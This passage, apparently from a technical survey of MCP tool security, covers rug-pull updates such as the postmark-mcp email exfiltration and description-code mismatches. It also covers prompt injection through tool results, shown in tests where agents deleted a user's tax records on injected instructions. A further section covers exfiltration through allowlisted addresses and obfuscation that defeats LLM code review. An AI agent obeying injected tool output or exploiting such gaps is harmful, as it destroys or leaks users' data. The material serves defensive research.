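For a local package, the operator can pin the version, which means installing one exact release instead of the newest. A hash of the files can then detect a substitution, but only when it is computed. *ToolContractGate* computes its hashes at start-up, so it would miss a file that someone edits afterwards. Checking before every call would leave less time for an unnoticed edit, but the client would still have to ensure that the file it checked is the one that runs.

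Pinning a package does not necessarily pin everything it uses. *MCP-38* describes a server that loads its main code from an outside host at runtime. An attacker who breaks into that host can change the tool without modifying the package the administrator approved.

### How much tools change without any attack

Chen and colleagues repeated their recorded test calls eleven times over eleven weeks on 59 tools from 16 real MCP servers. Replies from seven tools changed although the servers' recorded versions stayed the same. The researchers found no evidence of malice in any of the seven.

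Three of the tools reported weather or air quality, so their answers were expected to change. A fourth recommended pages of Amazon's cloud documentation. Its distance from the baseline rose from 0.10 after one day to the maximum of 1.00 by day 55, while two other tools on the same server did not change. The researchers attribute this to the documentation service behind the tool but could not identify the cause.

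The last three changed when the researchers reinstalled their servers at the same pinned versions. The servers' software development kit accepted a wide range of versions of a validation library, and reinstalling brought in one that worded its error messages differently. The change was harmless, but a malicious release of the library could have arrived the same way.

The researchers excluded an eighth tool, which lists the folders a file server may read. Its reply changed because someone had renamed a folder on the test machine. An automatic alarm could not easily have distinguished this from a change to the tool.

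Catalogue entries change too. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the official MCP registry for 89 days and found that 11.9% of server records changed within 30 days, but only 3.3% of the short server descriptions did. Bharti did not observe the tool definitions that servers send to clients, so these figures do not measure how often the text given to a model changes.

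*MCPShield* (2026) has a language model compare a tool's recent behaviour with a baseline period and score the drift from 1 to 5. It tells the model to reserve high scores for behaviour that conflicts with the tool's description or has risky side effects. This is sensible for ordinary maintenance, since operators would soon ignore alarms if every change were treated as an attack. However, a tool that returned slowly worsening exchange rates might still get a low score.

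### The postmark-mcp package

A real rug pull came to light in September 2025. The npm package `postmark-mcp` let agents send email through the Postmark service. According to the security company Koi, which discovered the attack, the developer had copied the code from Postmark's official repository and published it under the same name. The first fifteen versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to an address the developer controlled.

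The agent could not see the extra recipient. It called the tool to send an email, and the tool sent it and reported success. Koi describes the added line as the only change, so the hash of the package would have changed but the hash of the tool definition would not. Anyone who had pinned an earlier version would have kept the clean code.

Postmark said that it was not involved with the package and had not published its MCP server on npm before the incident. The attack therefore began as impersonation and later became a rug pull. An administrator who had checked the publisher against Postmark's own documentation could have rejected even the harmless first version.

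Koi and Postmark both emphasise the trust that the developer built over fifteen versions, but this seems to have taken very little time. The Hacker News (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September, and ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates version 1.0.16 to 17 September. If both dates are right, the package had a clean history of two days, so the number of versions is poor evidence of how long a package's record is.

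The damage is uncertain. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week. It guessed that 20% were in active use, across about 300 organisations, and that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen a day. The Hacker News put total downloads at 1,643, which is consistent with Koi's download figure, but downloads can include repeat installations and automated copies.

The public vulnerability database OSV published its record, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), on 26 September, nine days after the reported release. The developer deleted the package from npm when Koi made contact. This stopped new installations, but copies already on users' machines could keep forwarding email.

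### When the harm arrives and what carries it out

*Beyond Prompt Injection* (Kan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) classifies attacks through tools by whether the harm is present when the tool is admitted or arrives in an update, and by whether the tool's code does the harm or text leads the model to do it.

| | The tool's code does the harm | Text leads the model to do the harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Present at admission** | The converter copies private files from its first day | The converter's first description contains hidden instructions |
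| **Added by an update** | A later release starts copying private files | The provider adds instructions to the description or replies later |

The `postmark-mcp` attack belongs in the lower left cell. The malicious server in the NSA's WhatsApp example belongs in the lower right, because it replaced its harmless description after installation. Attacks in different cells require different checks. Reading the first description can catch only attacks in the upper right cell, and reviewing the code at admission can catch only those in the upper left.

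### The update experiment

Kan and colleagues tested whether an agent would keep working normally while an updated tool did harm in the background. The experiments covered seven agent frameworks: Gemini CLI, Codex CLI, Claude Code, DeepSeek Harness, OpenCode, Pi and Goose. The main tool tidied text written in Markdown, a simple formatting language, and did not need to read other files or contact any service.

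The researchers admitted a harmless version of the tool, then replaced it with an update that kept the same name, description, schema and normal function. In separate tests, the updated code tried to send a file of fake credentials to a receiver, place an order through a test service, or overwrite a research note. They counted an attack as successful only if the receiver, the service or the file showed the intended effect. The tests used only the researchers' own services and secrets.

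For comparison, they tested the other three cells of the classification. They added a language-model code reviewer that examined each tool at admission but not after an update. Each figure below is an average over the seven frameworks and three objectives, with 100 tasks per combination.

| When the harm arrives | What does the harm | Attack success (%) | Legitimate task completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
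| At admission | Tool code | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| At admission | Text read by the model | 2.9 | 9.5 |
| In an update | Tool code | 99.9 | 99.6 |
| In an update | Text read by the model | 20.2 | 96.4 |

The paper's headline figures are 97.6% attack success and 95.9% completion of the legitimate task. They match an average that includes additional runs with Qwen and DeepSeek models. Most of the experiment used GLM-5.3-Flash, even inside Claude Code and Codex CLI, so it did not test those products with their makers' own models.

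Attacks through updated code succeeded almost every time because the harmful operation was part of the program and ran whenever the agent called the tool correctly. In a further test with a tool for analysing tables, 33 badly formed calls produced neither the requested statistics nor the harm. The success rate therefore mostly measures how reliably the agents could call a tool, and the attack would work better with a more capable model.

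Text-based updates depended on the model following an instruction in the new description to make an additional call, but often it did only the user's task. The framework made a large difference. With the same model, Claude Code made additional calls in 297 of 300 tasks and OpenCode in none. Kan and colleagues suggest that the frameworks' own prompts may affect whether the model treats the added instruction as part of the task.

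The 20.2% average also understates the harm from text. In the file test, the model often overwrote the research note with the wrong words, which the researchers counted as a failed attack. Counting all overwritten notes as successes would raise the average to about 29.5%. *TrustShiftProbe* (2026), a benchmark of servers that behave honestly before turning harmful, also found substantial susceptibility among six agents, though the results varied with the kind of change.

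### What the experiment assumes

The attacker must control the tool's releases, either as its original provider or by taking over the account that publishes it. The tool must also have been harmless when the operator approved it. Kan and colleagues cite the precedent of XZ Utils, a compression library widely used on Linux, in which a maintainer spent about two years earning trust before adding a backdoor.

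The operator must also adopt the update. In the experiment, the researchers did this themselves by restarting or reloading each tool through the framework's normal mechanism. The 97.6% figure therefore doesn't account for the chance that a real user stays on an old version. For a tool on the provider's own server, this chance is close to zero because the provider can replace the code without the user doing anything.

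The advantage of starting with a harmless tool also depends on the added reviewer, which stopped every tool whose code was malicious from the start. Kan and colleagues state that the frameworks do not review code at admission by default. Without that review, an attacker could publish the malicious version on the first day.

### Why permissions survived and the model saw nothing

The frameworks attached permission to the tool's identity and to saved settings, such as whether the user trusted the current workspace, but not to the tool's code. So when the researchers loaded the update under the same name, the earlier settings still applied.

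Some frameworks asked for confirmation before each call, and the test software confirmed. A person would probably have confirmed too, because the request was still to tidy some text. Confirming a call authorises the agent to use the tool with those arguments but does not check the program that will run. The harmful operation also needed no new permissions, because the tool's process could already reach the files and services involved.

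The model's context contained the user's request, the tool's unchanged description, one ordinary call and a correct result. It held no malicious text for a prompt injection detector to find, and no suspicious instructions that a model could be trained to refuse. The harm happened inside the tool's process, which the model cannot observe.

A completed task also doesn't show that the tools behaved correctly. The updated tool was written to return its normal result even if the harmful operation failed. Chen and colleagues found a related problem with replacement tools that returned wrong values. The tools corrupted 93 of the 1,476 calls that the researchers could check, and at least one wrong value reached the agent in 15 of 16 tasks, but the benchmark recorded every task as a success.

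### What three defences caught

Kan and colleagues tested three ways of examining an update outside the model's context. The simplest, an integrity check that pins the approved code, blocked every malicious update, but it also held back every bug fix until someone approved the new release.

A looser check accepts an update if its file is similar enough to the old one. The researchers tried this on three malicious updates and 40 legitimate ones. A setting that stopped all three malicious updates also rejected 22 legitimate ones, including all 20 that added a feature. A setting that accepted all 40 legitimate updates stopped only one malicious update. The researchers' malicious change to a real Git tool altered the file less than a routine maintenance update had. The size of a change doesn't reliably indicate how dangerous it is, and the malicious change to `postmark-mcp` was also small, at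 one added line.

Code review by a language model did much better when the code was readable. It rejected 98.3% of malicious updates, and none of them ran. After the researchers obscured the code with a commercial program that some developers use to protect their intellectual property, the reviewer rejected only 6.7%, and the attack succeeded in 85.0% of tasks. These rates come from 60 reviews of each form of the code and cover only three harmful objectives, so they may not hold for other malicious programs.

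Two package scanners did no better at separating harmful from legitimate updates, because their results depended entirely on whether the code was readable or obscured. SkillFortify rejected every readable package, including all 20 legitimate ones, and accepted every obscured package. NVIDIA's SkillSpector accepted every readable package and rejected every obscured one. An operator could still refuse all obscured updates and review the rest, but would lose some legitimate tools.

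The third defence, runtime auditing, runs the updated tool in isolation and records what it does. It flagged all 30 runs of malicious tools and none of the 30 runs of harmless ones, whether or not the code was obscured. Further tests used updates that caused harm only under certain conditions. One caused harm only on certain inputs, and the audit missed it when the tests did not include those inputs. Another was inactive in the test environment but harmful in ordinary use, and an obscured version of it passed both the code review and the audit.

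An audit of a long document took 112.8 seconds on average and cost about 0.7 US cents in model fees. The code review used for comparison took 18 seconds and cost about 0.5 cents, although the researchers did not run the two under matched conditions. Kan and colleagues consider broader auditing costly, which is fair for a registry with thousands of updates, but the accounting firm could audit a dozen tools once in about 23 minutes for less than ten cents. Choosing what to test is harder for the firm, because each additional input or environment needs another run and the attacker may have picked a condition that nobody tries.

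Kan and colleagues conclude that approval should apply to the exact code that someone examined, including its installed dependencies, and should lapse when any of it changes. Signed definitions and re-approval work similarly for a tool's text. Approval of the exact code would have held back version 1.0.16 of `postmark-mcp` until someone looked at the new line. It cannot work for a converter that runs on its provider's server, because the firm never receives the code. The firm can only restrict what it sends and check what comes back.

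## Contract violation: tools that do other than they declare

An operator who has no record of a tool's past behavior can still compare its current behavior with its contract, the provider's declaration of what the tool does.

### What a tool declares

A tool contract has several layers. In MCP, software can read some of them, while others exist only in prose.

| Layer | Where the provider declares it | Can software read it? |
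|---|---|---|
| Input format | `inputSchema` | Yes |
| Output format | `outputSchema` (optional) | Yes |
| Function | Description | No, prose only |
| Permissions | Access scopes, if the server uses authorisation; otherwise the description | Scopes only |
| External connections | `openWorldHint`, with any addresses in the description | Only a yes or no |
| Side effects | `readOnlyHint`, `destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint`, with any details in the description | Only a yes or no |

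Access scopes are the named permissions attached to a client's token. They limit what the client may do at the server, but not which files or networks the tool's own code can reach.

Providers often leave out a tool's optional declarations. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) examined 1,856 tools. All had an input schema, but only 234 had an output schema and only 325 had annotations. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) found at least one behaviour hint on 74.0% of 98,291 tools from remote servers in the official registry. However, one publisher supplied 45% of the 98,291 tools and filled in every hint. Without that publisher, the share was 52.8%.

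MCP's defaults treat a tool with missing hints as one that may destroy data and contact outside systems, so a missing hint should make a client more careful. In practice, the hints seldom change what clients do. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang et al., 2026) traced the code of 41 open-source hosts and agent development kits. In 39 of them, a destructive label had no effect on whether the software asked the user for approval. By default, 32 of these had no approval step, and the other seven asked for approval even for ordinary calls.

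Model Context Protocol's March 2026 post distinguishes hints such as these, which inform a client's decisions, from contracts, which another part of the system must enforce. A provider could list the converter's permitted addresses in the tool's `_meta` field, which accepts custom entries, but an ordinary client would not be built to read them.

Tools violate even the parts of their contracts that software can read. In a post on Apple's developer site, *Xcode 26.3 MCP server output missing `structredContent`*, a developer reports that Apple's own server declares an output schema for a tool but returns no structured result. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) records a more serious fault, in which a server reports success although the tool has failed. The agent may then tell the user that a job is done when it isn't.

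These layers leave out some facts that an agent needs. If a payment call times out, the agent doesn't know whether the money left the account, and it may pay twice if it tries again. The provider can set `idempotentHint` to signal that repeating a call is safe. But Trofimov and Novikov point out that no annotation gives the server a reference for recognising the second attempt, or gives the agent a way to check whether the first one worked.

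Tools that each keep their contracts can also produce a bad result together. In another example, an agent with a budget of €1,500 books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both calls succeed. The agent then cancels the hotel to get back under budget, but the flight turns out to be non-refundable.

### Drift, violation or both

Suppose the accounting firm's currency converter has a description that promises to use today's rate and store nothing.

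| What the converter does | Has it drifted? | Does it violate its contract? |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to another bank's daily rates, which differ slightly | Yes | No |
| Has kept a log of every amount since its first release | No | Yes |
| Starts keeping that log after an update | Yes | Yes |

Whether a change to a tool violates its contract depends on how precise the contract is. If a currency converter's description promises today's rate, switching to a rate source that doesn't update at weekends violates the contract, because on Sunday the converter returns Friday's rate. If the description promised only to convert currencies, the same switch would not be a violation. A provider can therefore avoid violations by promising very little.

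A tool can do what it declares and still be unacceptable. A converter could declare that it sells every amount to advertisers, and then do so. It would show neither drift nor a contract violation, so the firm would be protected only if the administrator had read the description and rejected the tool.

### Descriptions that do not match the code

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, give a formal test for this kind of mismatch. A tool $T$ is inconsistent if

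$$\text{DCI}(T) := (\Phi_{\text{claim}} \neq \Phi_{\text{act}}) \lor (\Psi_{\text{act}} \nsubseteq \Psi_{\text{claim}})$$

Here $\Phi$ stands for the tool's functions and $\Psi$ for its effects on its surroundings, such as files it writes or data it sends. The claimed functions and effects come from the tool's description, and the actual ones come from its code. The functions must match exactly, but the actual effects only have to be among those claimed. A converter is therefore consistent if its description says it may keep a log but it never does.

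In this definition, a tool's description consists of its name, input schema and prose description. It excludes the output schema and annotations, so a false read-only hint alone would not make a tool inconsistent.

The researchers divide inconsistencies into seven subtypes, the first four about function and the last three about side effects. To test their detector, DCIChecker, they altered real tools to make 40 inconsistent ones of each subtype. The last column shows how many DCIChecker detected.

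| Subtype | Example with the converter | Detected, of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared functionality | It also looks up the local sales tax and adds it to the amount | 38 |
| Overclaimed functionality | The description promises 150 currencies, but the code supports 30 | 40 |
| Misclaimed functionality | It returns a weather forecast | 40 |
| Ambiguous functionality | The description is "processes amounts" | 26 |
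| Resource overconsumption | It downloads the whole history of exchange rates before each conversion | 40 |
| State mutation | It changes who may open the receipts folder | 39 |
| Data leakage | It sends each amount to an analytics company | 40 |

Ambiguity fits the definition poorly. The formula compares a tool's claimed function with its actual one, but a vague description doesn't specify any particular function. This may be why DCIChecker did worst on that subtype, since the model has to judge whether a description is too vague.

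### How DCIChecker works

DCIChecker first searches a server's source code for the usual ways of registering a tool. It extracts each tool's name, schema, description and main function, then follows that function's calls to other functions in the same project, up to three levels deep. It ignores general-purpose library code but lists sensitive operations, such as web requests and reads of stored passwords, along with their arguments where it can determine them.

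DCIChecker then gives the description and the collected code to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and asks it two questions. The direct question is whether the description and code are consistent, and the reverse question is whether they are inconsistent. If the model finds a mismatch, it also names the subtype. DCIChecker accepts the two answers if they agree, including on the subtype. Otherwise, it uses a third prompt to give the model the reasons for both answers and ask for a final decision.

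Asking both questions matters because the wording strongly affects the answer. The researchers compared the methods on 400 real tools they had checked by hand. Precision is the share of flagged tools that were inconsistent, and recall is the share of inconsistent tools the method flagged.

| Method | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question only | 95.88 | 47.21 |
| Reverse question only | 78.80 | 100.00 |
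| Both questions, with arbitration | 96.00 | 97.46 |

The model accepted more than half of the inconsistent tools when it was asked only the direct question. Asking only the reverse question caught all of them, but the model also wrongly flagged many consistent tools. The two answers differed for 153 of the 400 tools (38%), and the third prompt decided those cases.

DCIChecker found 192 of the 197 inconsistent tools in this sample, while the researchers' reconstruction of an earlier method called MCPDiff found 90 and the code scanner Bandit found 34. Bandit checks for insecure code, so it isn't designed to flag a safe function with a false description.

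### How common the mismatches are

Shi and colleagues ran DCIChecker on 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python. It flagged 1,907 tools, or 9.93%. It could not check 2,170 of the tools because they had no description. Among the 17,030 it did check, the flagged share was 11.20%. Of the servers, 775 (35%) had at least one flagged tool.

These figures are probably a little low. DCIChecker had flagged half of the 400 tools in the accuracy test, a much higher share than in the full dataset, which inflated its measured recall. Among the 200 tools it had passed, the researchers found five (2.5%) that were inconsistent. If the same share holds for all 15,123 tools it passed in the full dataset, it missed about 380. Its recall would then be about 83%, and about 13% of the checked tools would be inconsistent. This estimate is rough because it depends on only five cases.

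Most of the mismatches (75.2%) concerned function. Overclaiming was the most common subtype, at 35.4% of all cases. The subtypes involving undeclared side effects are more worrying for security. They were the main problem in 24.8% of cases, or about 470 tools (2.8% of those checked).

DCIChecker reads code without running it, so it would miss behaviour that depends on a remote service. It also cannot check tools that run on a provider's own server, because it needs their source code.

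### Carelessness and malice

Shi and colleagues count mismatches regardless of intent, which can't be inferred from a mismatch alone. Many mismatches seem to come from carelessness. A developer may update the code and forget the description, or describe a feature and never build it. MCP's Python development kit can take a tool's description from the comment at the top of its function, which the developer may have written for other programmers or left out.

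The mismatches also cluster. Servers with three or more inconsistent tools made up 8.27% of the total but contributed 60.30% of the cases. On servers with several inconsistent tools, about two-thirds of those tools had the server's most common subtype. The researchers think shared templates and writing habits may explain this.

Researchers identified the consequences of mismatches between tools' descriptions and their behavior by reading the code of real tools. One tool was described as providing local weather forecasts, but its code fetched exchange rates. An agent that chose it for a weather question would fail at the task, but there would probably be no further harm.

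Other cases could do more damage. According to its description, a tool for submitting orders to a financial exchange would ask for the user's explicit approval first, but its code submitted the order immediately. This is worse than openly having no confirmation step, because an agent that expects the tool to ask might skip its own check. Another tool was described as running database queries "safely" but ran any command it received, including ones that changed the data.

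Some side effects were smaller. A tool for saving generated code also made the file executable, and another that extracted text from documents left a copy of its intermediate results on disk after every call.

Two tools exposed private data. One was supposed to repeat a message back, but it added a secret key from the server's settings to its reply. This looks more like a leftover test than a theft, since the key went to the agent that made the call and not to the tool's author. The other tool, described as "Convert local PDF file to Markdown using OCR", uploaded the file to an outside service. The researchers treat the description as a false claim that the conversion happens locally. The developer may have meant only that the file is local, but the upload exposes a confidential document either way.

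An attacker could use any of these mismatches deliberately, and the researchers list malicious exploitation as a further consequence. Their cases show how such an attack could work, but the researchers don't identify a tool whose author intended harm. Intent matters to an operator mainly after the mismatch is discovered. A careless developer may fix the description when someone reports it, but if the provider is malicious, the operator has reason to remove all of its tools.

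### Results that carry instructions

A tool can fully comply with its contract and still return text that redirects the agent. Suppose the accounting firm's agent uses an email tool to read an invoice, and the sender has added an instruction to forward the firm's other invoices. The tool has done what it declared, and the message body is text, as the output schema requires, so this is a prompt injection without a contract violation.

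A strict output schema helps with some tools, though an email tool has to return free text. If the converter may return only an amount, a rate and a date, its structured result can't contain a sentence. But under the Model Context Protocol specification, a tool that returns structured data should also return the same data as plain text, for older clients. The schema doesn't cover this text, so a client that validates the structured version but gives the model the text version is passing on unchecked output.

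Early tests found these attacks most effective at extracting the user's information. *More Vulnerable than You Think* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) inserted attacks into the last tool result of 200 partly completed tasks and gave the tasks to nine models from the GPT-4o period or earlier. Attempts to extract the user's information succeeded in 77.8% to 98.8% of cases, attempts to replace the user's task in 9.5% to 51.2%, and attempts to alter the agent's answer in 7.2% to 37.0%. GPT-4o leaked information in 86.0% of cases, yet its task completion rate fell only from 75.5% to 73.1%, so most users would not have noticed anything wrong.

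In a much more recent test by Yao and colleagues, the user asked an agent to list some notes and delete one called "old draft". The tool that listed the notes was read-only, but after the titles it returned an instruction to delete "tax records 2025" as well. The researchers worded the instruction in four ways, including as a note from the owner and as an error message, and ran each version through four agent development kits. They tested five low-cost models, with 240 runs each.

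| Model | Runs in which the agent deleted the tax records, of 240 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 215 |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 153 |
| Mistral Small 2603 | 101 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0 |

The choice of development kit made little difference. The user had already asked for a deletion, so the extra one may have seemed like part of the task. An unrelated instruction might have worked less often. The test also didn't include any of the leading models.

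The listing tool really was read-only, and the deletion tool deleted what the agent told it to, so a check on either tool's contract would have found nothing wrong. In some runs, the deletion tool would not delete anything unless the model set a `confirm` argument to true. This hardly helped, because even when the injected text didn't mention the argument, the models set it themselves and deleted the records in 127 of 169 attempts.

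A result can also mislead an agent without giving it any instruction. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026) planted a false code in an artificial assignment task for Claude Opus 5. The model adopted the code in 14 of 24 trials when it came in a tool result, but in none of the 22 scorable trials when the same kind of claim came in one of the model's own earlier messages. These are small samples from one task, but they suggest that a wrong exchange rate would be quite persuasive simply because a tool had returned it.

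Agents trained to ignore every instruction in a tool result would fail at ordinary tasks. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a training method against prompt injection, gives the example of a page that asks the user to enter a code sent to their inbox. An agent that ignored that instruction could not finish the task. The agent has to judge whether an instruction serves the user's request, which a format check can't do.

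### Skill permissions that some software ignores

Some declarations have no effect because the software that receives them doesn't enforce them. For example, the header of an agent skill can contain an `allowed-tools` field, which names the tools the skill may use. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* that the specification doesn't require any software to enforce this field.

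Anthropic's Claude Code applies the field listing a skill's tools when it authorises tool use, but the company's Agent SDK, a kit for building other agents, does not read that field. If a skill for extracting text from PDFs lists only a file reader, it can still use any tool granted by an application built with the SDK, perhaps including email.

Li and colleagues describe the resulting gap with two sets. $\mathcal{A}$ contains every action available to the agent, and $\mathcal{D}_i \subseteq \mathcal{A}$ contains the actions that skill $i$ declares. The user approves $\mathcal{D}_i$, but the skill can take any action in $\mathcal{A}$ unless the software enforces the declaration. The undeclared actions, $\mathcal{A} \setminus \mathcal{D}_i$, remain available in every later session without another approval. In December 2025, security researchers exploited this gap to run live ransomware through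 a skill.

An operator can still restrict a skill by running it in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to files and networks. But a skill doesn't have to list everything it needs, so the operator has to guess how much access the sandbox can block before the skill stops working.

### Protocol rules that libraries do not check

MCP also sets rules for the messages themselves, and most developers rely on the official development kits to apply them. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPGuard*, looked for rules in the specification that the kits fail to enforce, which they call conformance gaps. If $C_s$ is the set of rules about message format, $C_b$ the set of rules about behaviour and $V_I$ the set that kit $I$ enforces, then

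$$\text{Gap}(I) = (C_s \setminus V_I) \cup (C_b \setminus V_I)$$

MCPGuard checks the format rules by comparing the protocol's machine-readable schema with the kit's own data models, then tests each difference by giving the kit a forbidden value. In one case, the specification limits a number to between 0 and 1, but the Python kit accepted 1001. The behaviour rules exist only in prose, so MCPGuard uses a language model to compare each rule with the relevant code, taking three votes on whether a check is missing. The researchers then examine the wider code and, where possible, run a test.

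They confirmed 13 gaps in the Python kit and 19 in the TypeScript kit, with seven common to both. Most involved badly formed values, such as an invalid web address in a field reserved for one. Only 5 of the language model's 39 candidates were confirmed, against 27 of the 44 from the schema comparison. DCIChecker's flags were far more reliable than those from MCPGuard's language model, perhaps because DCIChecker gives its model more of the code on which a tool depends, while MCPGuard limits each extract to 4,000 characters.

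The official conformance tests didn't reveal any of these gaps. Both kits passed all 42 applicable checks, but these mostly send valid messages and verify the response, so a kit can pass without rejecting anything.

Sun and colleagues then sent malformed messages to 32 public servers, all of which accepted invalid web addresses in two fields that a client uses to describe itself. This is a weakness in validation and not yet an attack, since an invalid address does harm only if other software later displays or opens it. The accounting firm would be more concerned about its client accepting malformed data from a provider, which the probe did not test.

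The servers were stricter when the malformed address was part of a request for data. Of the 21 servers that supported such requests, 15 rejected it, five tried to look it up and found nothing, and one accepted it.

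## Controls while a tool runs

The accounting firm's agent is about to ask the converter for the value of 84.50 US dollars in euros. The firm can check that the tool is the one it approved, that the firm's policy permits these arguments, that the converter's process is allowed to reach the address it contacts, and that the result matches the provider's declaration. The firm can also control which later actions the result may influence. Some of these checks need only the messages between client and server, while others need access to the machine that runs the tool.

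### A proxy for every call

In VentureBeat, Kale proposes a verification proxy, a program between the client and the MCP server that makes three checks on every call. Discovery binding checks that the tool is the one whose behaviour the agent accepted earlier. Endpoint allowlisting compares the server's outbound connections with the addresses the provider declared. If a currency converter declares `api.exchangerate.host` but connects to another address, the proxy terminates the converter. Output-schema validation compares the reply with the declared format and flags unexpected fields or text that resembles injected instructions.

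The checks rely on a behavioural specification, which lists the addresses a tool contacts, the data it reads and writes, and its side effects. The provider would include it in the tool's signed attestation. But a malicious provider could list its own data-collection address, so someone at the firm would still have to review the list.

Kale also estimates what provenance and runtime checks each catch:

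| Attack | Provenance | Runtime checks | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool impersonation | Publisher identity | Nothing without discovery binding | High without discovery integrity |
| Schema manipulation | Nothing | Only oversharing, given a policy on parameters | Medium |
| Behavioural drift | Nothing after signing | Strong, given monitoring of endpoints and outputs | Low to medium |
| Instructions in a description | Nothing | Little, unless a separate step cleans descriptions | High |
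| One tool invoking another | Weak | Partial, given limits on outbound destinations | Medium to high |

These ratings are Kale's judgements, and Kale reports no tests to support them. The rating for behavioural drift looks too optimistic, because it assumes that the operator can monitor the tool's connections and that harmful behaviour shows up in those connections or in the tool's outputs.

*Securing the Tool Layer* presents ShieldMCP, which also sits between client and server. It checks the structure of calls and replies and tries to judge their intent.

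### Checking that the tool is the approved one

*MCP-38* points out that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) can't verify that a tool is unchanged. The proxy can therefore compare the hash of each tool definition with the approved one, as ETDI does, and remove any definitions that no longer match before the model reads them. It should check each tool separately because MCP lets the tool list vary with the caller's permissions, so a hash of the whole list could raise a false alarm.

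This check doesn't cover the code on a remote server. The July 2026 revision lets such a server run behind an ordinary load balancer, which spreads requests across several machines (Model Context Protocol, 2026). During a server update, one call could therefore reach the old release and the next the new one, without the client noticing.

Discovery binding also preserves a bad initial choice. If the administrator approved the stranger's converter, the proxy will keep the agent using it.

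Kale would introduce discovery binding third, after the allowlist and output validation, and only for tools that handle credentials, personal data or financial information. For a firm that uses remote tools, starting with discovery binding makes more sense, because comparing hashes takes little work and doesn't require access to the provider's machines.

### Checking the arguments and permissions

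*ToolContractGate* compares each proposed call with a versioned contract that the operator has approved. The contract is linked to an OpenAPI document, a standard description of a web service's interface. At start-up, the program checks the document against a stored hash. It then applies ten checks to each call:

| Check | The call fails if | Default action |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | no contract has the supplied identifier | Block |
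| Version | the contract does not allow the requested version | Block |
| Tool binding | the tool's name differs from the one in the contract | Block |
| Scope | the caller lacks a required permission | Block |
| Input schema | the arguments do not fit the schema | Block |
| Provenance | the interface document failed its check at start-up | Block |
| Side effect | the request declares a stronger effect than the contract allows | Block |
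| Confirmation | the contract requires confirmation and the request explicitly reports none | Block |
| Payload limit | the arguments are too large | Allow with a warning |
| Audit class | the request declares a less sensitive class than the contract | Hold for review |

A request to the converter that lacked a currency code would fail the schema check. A request that declared a write would fail the side-effect check if the contract allowed only reading.

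In a test on 45 constructed cases, the program detected all 35 unsafe ones, blocking 29, holding three for review and allowing three with a warning. It allowed all ten safe cases. Checking the input schema alone detected only eight of the unsafe cases, so the other checks were needed to detect the remaining 27. However, the unsafe cases were written to break the program's rules, so the perfect score shows that the program applies those rules correctly but gives little idea of how many real attacks would break them.

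The program only returns a decision, which the agent's software must then enforce. It also relies on accurate and complete information about the call. If a request omits its side-effect level, the program skips the side-effect comparison, and it doesn't treat a missing confirmation flag as a refusal.

The bigger limitation is that the checks miss backend changes that leave every visible declaration the same. A converter that began storing every amount would pass all ten checks, because the hash covers the interface document and not the running code.

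A valid call may also exceed the caller's authority. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (Liu, 2026) requires an active grant that matches the caller, the operation, its permissions and the resource it will actually use. A user's approval can't replace a missing grant. This rule would help if an injected instruction led someone to approve a payment that the agent had no authority to make.

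Liu built these checks into a central runtime called HCP and, separately, into a gateway. Each version blocked all 18 scripted violations and completed all 25 legitimate workflows, which suggests that the rules matter more than the software design. Liu also ran 24 tasks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark that hides attackers' instructions in data an agent reads. Without protection, a DeepSeek model achieved four of the attackers' goals. Both versions blocked every attacker call. But Liu derived the grants from the benchmark's reference solutions, which a firm wouldn't have, and acknowledges that such strict grants can prevent legitimate variations.

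A grant for a destination doesn't control what the agent sends there. If the converter accepted an optional note, the agent could put a client's name in it and still make an authorised call. One remedy is to give the agent a handle, a reference to confidential data that it can pass to approved tools but cannot read. In Liu's tests, this blocked every attempt to leak data through handles. It works only if the agent cannot get the same text another way.

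### Who can observe outbound connections

A proxy between the client and a remote server can monitor the messages they exchange, but not the converter's request to an exchange-rate service, which starts on the server's machine and doesn't pass through the proxy. Kale suggests a "network-aware sidecar", a helper program beside the tool, but the firm can't install one on the provider's machine.

The operating system can provide evidence of what a local tool does. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) uses eBPF, a Linux technology for running small verified programs inside the kernel. These programs can record when a tool starts another process, opens a file or uses the network. They run separately from the tool, so a compromised tool can less easily interfere with them. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) instead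 runs MCP servers in a sandbox that logs their outbound web requests.

Both methods require the operator to run the server. If a converter runs on the provider's infrastructure, only the provider and the companies that run its machines and network can observe the converter's outbound connections. The provider could share its logs, but a dishonest provider could omit entries. Kale recommends endpoint allowlisting as the minimum protection, but the firm can't apply it to provider-hosted tools, whose code it is least able to inspect.

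Even a working allowlist can't stop data theft through a permitted address. Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* with Meta's MCPGuard-Dynamic, which restricts the files and network destinations a tool can access. (Sun and colleagues' MCPGuard serves a different purpose.) Aun and colleagues wrote a signed text-recognition tool that kept data from earlier calls and added it to its next request to the permitted text-recognition service. The strongest configuration blocked a direct connection to an unlisted address in every trial, but the hidden data got through in every trial.

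Of 91 generated variants of such attacks, an allowlist of this kind stopped all 71 that contacted an attacker's own address and none of the 20 that used a permitted one. The overall rate of 78% is a poor measure of real protection, since an attacker who knows about the allowlist would choose a permitted address. A currency converter's provider, for example, might even operate the exchange-rate service that it declares.

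### Checking the result before using it

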